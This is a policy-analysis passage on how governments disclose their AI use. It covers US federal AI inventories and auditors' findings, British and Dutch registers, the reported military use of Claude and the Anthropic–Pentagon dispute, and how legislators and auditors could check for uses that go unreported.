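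None of the 32 fields records which model the agency uses, how many people use it or how often, though officials sometimes name a model anyway. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counted 25 mentions of Anthropic's Claude, mostly at the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services, and 102 uses of Microsoft's Copilot. An inventory is therefore fairly good evidence of what an agency uses AI for, but poor evidence of how much it uses it. Unlike most agencies, the Department of Energy also publishes estimated licence counts for common uses, but a licence shows only that somebody could use a tool.

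Agencies can report everyday uses in much less detail. OMB lists 20 that an agency may report once for the whole organisation, including drafting documents, generating code and managing cybersecurity controls. This sensibly avoids thousands of repeated entries for the same chatbot, but frontier models are especially good at several of these tasks. An agent that rewrites an agency's payment software could be reported in the same entry as a code-completion tool, unless the agency judged the agent's work to be high-impact.

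The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't file an inventory of their AI use. Other agencies leave out AI in national security systems and most AI used for basic or applied research. They may keep an entry off the public list if, for example, freedom-of-information law would exempt it from disclosure, but OMB doesn't let them withhold entries to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment.

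The 2025 inventories contain 3,611 uses, up 69% from the updated 2024 total of 2,133 given by the trade publication FedScoop. GovExec reports growth of 105%, but it starts from an early 2024 count of 1,757, and several agencies filed late that year. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to changes in reporting, mainly the inclusion of research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the total rose 51%, from 2,115 to 3,186. Some of that is probably better reporting too, but use has clearly grown. At 11 agencies, generative AI uses rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025).

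### What auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed 23 civilian agencies' inventories in 2023. GAO told 15 agencies to add required information and make their data comply with the rules.

The inventories still have large gaps. The think tank Brookings found in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) that more than 85% of the 2025 entries for deployed high-impact AI lacked some of the required information about safeguards. It also noted that the inventories leave out AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office set up in 2025.

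Agencies decide for themselves which uses are high-impact. Under the Biden administration, the stricter rules applied if AI could "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Now they apply only if the AI's output is the "principal basis" for the outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across two years and found that agencies had downgraded 32 of them, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement. Some of the downgraded tools sort threats at FBI field offices. The sorting affects which threats a person looks at first, though an agency can argue that the person still makes the final decision.

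Entries can also disappear. FedScoop reports that the FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, a service that can recognise faces, was in the 2023 inventory but not the 2024 one. The FBI may have stopped using it, or someone may have classified it differently. It is hard to tell which, partly because some agencies don't keep the identification numbers that would let readers follow an entry from year to year.

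The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, published no inventory of its AI uses from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* reports that the agency had an internal list of 21 uses for 2024, which it showed to auditors. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that SBA officials could not determine why the agency had published nothing, and blamed missing documents and staff turnover. The lapse looks like disorganisation, but it left the public as uninformed as deliberate concealment would have.

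### The British and Dutch registers

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers a narrower set of tools, mainly those that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or interact with the public directly. Each record describes how the tool works, who supplied it, what data it uses and its risks. The government made the standard mandatory for its departments in February 2024. By January 2025 the register held only 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. In an earlier survey by the National Audit Office, 37% of the 87 public bodies that responded were using AI. These figures don't give a compliance rate, because nobody had a complete list of the tools the standard covered.

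The Netherlands opened its algorithm register in December 2022, and registration was still voluntary when the Netherlands Court of Audit examined it two years later. The auditors asked 70 government organisations what AI they had and learned of 433 systems, some of them only experiments. The register listed 5% of the 433 systems, or about 22. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the 433.

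The Dutch audit is more useful than a simple count of records because it compared the register with a second list. But the organisations also supplied the second list, so a system that an organisation had forgotten or decided not to mention would be missing from both.

### Military and intelligence use

Some of the most consequential government uses are outside these lists by design. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act similarly excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. If a defence ministry shares such a system with the police for ordinary law enforcement, the system is no longer used exclusively for those purposes, so the Act covers the police's use.

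Defence ministries can count their AI without publishing the details. A 2022 GAO report described a Pentagon inventory that listed 685 AI projects and left out classified work. The Pentagon also announces some uses itself, such as GenAI.mil, a website it opened in December 2025 to offer its staff commercial chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini.

The public learned about more sensitive uses in other ways. On 13 February 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the US military had used Claude in its operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president. The newspaper cited people familiar with the matter and said the military had access to Claude through Palantir, a data-analysis company that works with Anthropic. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Axios could not confirm what Claude had done in the operation (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks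 Anthropic feud*, 2026).

Two days later, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quoted an unnamed senior official who said an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive whether the raid had involved Claude. Anthropic had already denied discussing specific operations with the department, or with partners such as Palantir "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". The accounts conflict unless the question came up in one of those technical discussions.

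This arose from a disagreement over what the military could do with the model. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how, on 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. The judge called the government's record justifying these actions "slim" and ruled for Anthropic in August. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a different law by two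 votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the majority as saying that the Defense Department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security work.

By then the department was already replacing the model. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites officials who described a fast-tracked migration and early deployments of other frontier models tuned for military use. The Intercept had meanwhile sued for records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and published what it obtained in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

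The evidence for each of these claims varies a good deal:

| Claim | Public evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The Defense Department ran classified work on Claude | Officials' account of moving that work elsewhere | Confirmed |
| OpenAI, Google and xAI also work with the military | Records released after a lawsuit | Confirmed |
| Anthropic wanted to exclude two kinds of use | Anthropic's stated position in the dispute | Confirmed |
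| The military used Claude in the Maduro operation | Unnamed sources | Reported, not confirmed |
| Claude had a particular role in the operation | None | Unknown |
| An Anthropic executive asked Palantir about the raid | One unnamed official | At odds with Anthropic's denial |

Almost all of this information came from leaks, a lawsuit and a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. If the two had agreed on terms, the public might have learned much less about the classified use of Claude. The Pentagon's relations with its other AI suppliers are less contentious, so the lack of similar stories about their models is weak evidence about how the military uses them.

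### Chatbots that nobody approved

An inventory also misses tools that officials use on their own initiative. *Generative AI is already widespread in the public sector* (2024) reports an Alan Turing Institute survey of 938 British public-service workers, in which 22% actively used a generative AI system and 45% knew of such use in their area of work. Only 32% thought their workplace had clear guidance. The survey didn't establish how much of this use was unapproved, and without clear guidance many workers may not have known either.

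Network logs can show AI use that people don't admit to. Netskope, a security company that monitors its clients' internet traffic, reported in 2025 that 72% of the people using generative AI at work did so through personal accounts. That figure covers companies in many industries, so the share in government could be quite different. Logs also miss an official who photographs a document and uploads it from a private phone.

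An automated alert can reveal a single case of AI use. Politico reported in January 2026 that the acting head of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer, setting off automated warnings. The documents were not classified, and the official had special permission to use ChatGPT. The warnings were therefore about the contents of the files, which permission to use the tool would not have covered.

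Giving staff an approved chatbot should reduce unapproved use. FedScoop reports that, according to an OMB official, more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot in 2025. But an approved tool doesn't always leave a record that an auditor can examine later. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that National Archives guidance exempts AI used for "personal convenience" from record-keeping rules. In Britain, by contrast, New Scientist used freedom-of-information law in 2025 to obtain a minister's ChatGPT conversations, which was possible only because the records existed.

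### Unreleased models in government hands

Governments also have access to models that companies have not released. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar testing, and the voluntary White House framework for reviewing powerful models could extend this access.

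Testing a model could turn into using it for an agency's regular work. An agency checking how well a model finds software flaws might ask it to examine the agency's own systems, and keep using it if the results are good. The inventory might not show this, because OMB's research exemption could cover the tests and a national security system would be exempt in any case. A legislator could reasonably ask each testing office which unreleased models it holds, who else in government has access, and whether any of the work goes beyond evaluation.

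### Who could check

Inspectors general are in the best position to find missing entries because they work inside an agency, can read its records and interview its staff, and don't report only to its managers. Their independence is limited because the president can remove them, and removed more than a dozen in January 2025. GAO also has wide access and can compare agencies. Neither GAO nor an inspector general can force an agency to follow their recommendations.

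Legislative committees can do more, since they can call witnesses, issue subpoenas and attach conditions to budgets. After GAO's report on the SBA, a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would require the agency to report its AI use to Congress every year, according to FedScoop. The agency would still write these reports itself.

Courts can order an agency to release documents, as The Intercept's lawsuit shows, but only if someone sues and knows roughly what to ask for. Judges are also cautious about military matters. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* describes an earlier ruling in which the appeals court weighed financial harm to one company against judicial management of military AI "during an active military conflict".

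Suppliers may hold the best evidence of how much a government uses a model. An AI company normally counts each customer's tokens for billing, and an auditor could compare those bills with the inventory. But agencies often buy through intermediaries. When an agency uses Claude on a Palantir platform, for example, the government's contract may name only Palantir, and Anthropic may see total usage but not which office or operation it was for. Anthropic may see even less when the model runs on a classified network.

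A supplier also has commercial reasons not to ask. One Pentagon official told Axios that the department needed to reconsider its partnership with any company that would jeopardise an operation's success. Whatever Anthropic said to Palantir, other suppliers have now seen that a dispute with the Pentagon can put a partnership at risk. A legal duty to give usage totals to an auditor would protect suppliers better than relying on them to raise concerns voluntarily.

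### Finding a missing entry at the SBA

An outsider can compare an inventory with contract records. The SBA's fraud pilot shows how this works and where it becomes uncertain.

The search starts with the agency's contracts with companies that sell AI. HigherGov (2026), a database of government contracts, lists a $300,000 order from the SBA to Palantir for a "Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp", running from 5 January to 4 April 2026. FedScoop noticed the order in federal spending records that January.

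The SBA published an inventory of seven AI uses in March. The next step is to search it for an entry that matches the Palantir contract's vendor, purpose or dates. In September, the SBA's inspector general reported that the inventory omitted a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) links this finding to the Palantir contract, and the two descriptions fit well. But GAO's May report also mentioned a pilot that tested AI on fraud in SBA data. An auditor would have to establish whether these were one project or two before counting the missing entries.

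Timing might explain the omission, but it is a weak excuse. The contract began two weeks after the deadline for filing with OMB, but OMB's rules also cover AI that an agency is still acquiring, and the SBA was probably already arranging the purchase in December. The pilot was also under way when the SBA published its list in March.

The remaining dispute was over risk. SBA managers told the inspector general that the pilot was not high-impact, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent, but the inspector general disagreed. The SBA accepted all six recommendations, including one to set up a process to collect every AI use across the agency.

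The SBA project was missing from the one list designed to include it, although anyone who knew where to look could find it elsewhere. Nothing here suggests that the agency was hiding it. The contract was public in January, and in July SBA (2026) announced that it was formalising the pilot and expanding its use of Palantir's software.

The comparison can miss frontier AI use in several ways. A contract's title doesn't show whether the software relies on a frontier model. Federal contract data cover only contracts of $10,000 or more, and Defense Department contracts appear after a 90-day delay, according to ProPublica. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 a year, so an agency could give its entire staff access for far less than the reporting threshold.

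Descriptions can also give too little detail to match with anything. Fortune (2025) found a US immigration service contract, worth less than $100,000, for a Palantir platform to vet "wedding-based schemes", but few other details. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, found about $28 million in Palantir contracts at the Department of Agriculture for work on food-assistance fraud. It filed a freedom-of-information request because the department had disclosed so little about them (EPIC, 2026).

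### Can secret reports to legislators be enough?

Governments have good reasons to keep some uses secret. If an enemy knew which model helped an army choose targets, it could study the public version for weaknesses and try to feed misleading data to the army's version. Even a list of purposes might reveal which threats an intelligence agency was watching. Disclosure could also expose a supplier's staff and data centres to attack.

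These reasons apply to details more than to the existence of rules. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argues for safeguards on secret uses as well as public releases. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) writes that safeguards must address "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors". This argument is strong because a review before release doesn't cover what an agency does with a model afterwards. People wrongly flagged by a secret system also have little chance of finding out, so they can't challenge the decision.

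In 2024, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union proposed an independent body to oversee AI in national security, modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes. But such a body could be weakened, as that board was in January 2025, when the president removed three of its members and left it without the quorum it needed for much of its work.

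Confidential reporting to legislators would address most of the security objection. The US intelligence committees already receive secret briefings, and the law requires the government to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. In October 2024, the Biden White House told defence and intelligence agencies to list their high-impact AI uses each year, so it evidently considered this practical. A useful report to a committee would include each model's supplier, purpose and monthly usage, as well as the details that a company's declaration should give.

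Such a report would only partly achieve the Brennan Center's aim, because telling a committee about a dangerous use doesn't stop it. Secrecy also limits what legislators can do with the information. In 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence at a public hearing whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. The director answered "No, sir". Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was wrong but could not say so in public, and the public learned the truth from a leak three months later.

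Two additions would make confidential reports more effective. Suppliers could send their usage totals directly to auditors with security clearance, so that the committee doesn't depend on the agency's word. The government could also publish the number of uses it keeps secret, divided into broad groups such as intelligence analysis, targeting and logistics. OMB similarly requires civilian agencies to publish how many uses they have both withheld from their public inventories and exempted from a safety requirement by waiver. An enemy would learn very little from these counts, but if the total rose from 40 to 400 in a year, legislators without access to the secret reports would know to ask why.
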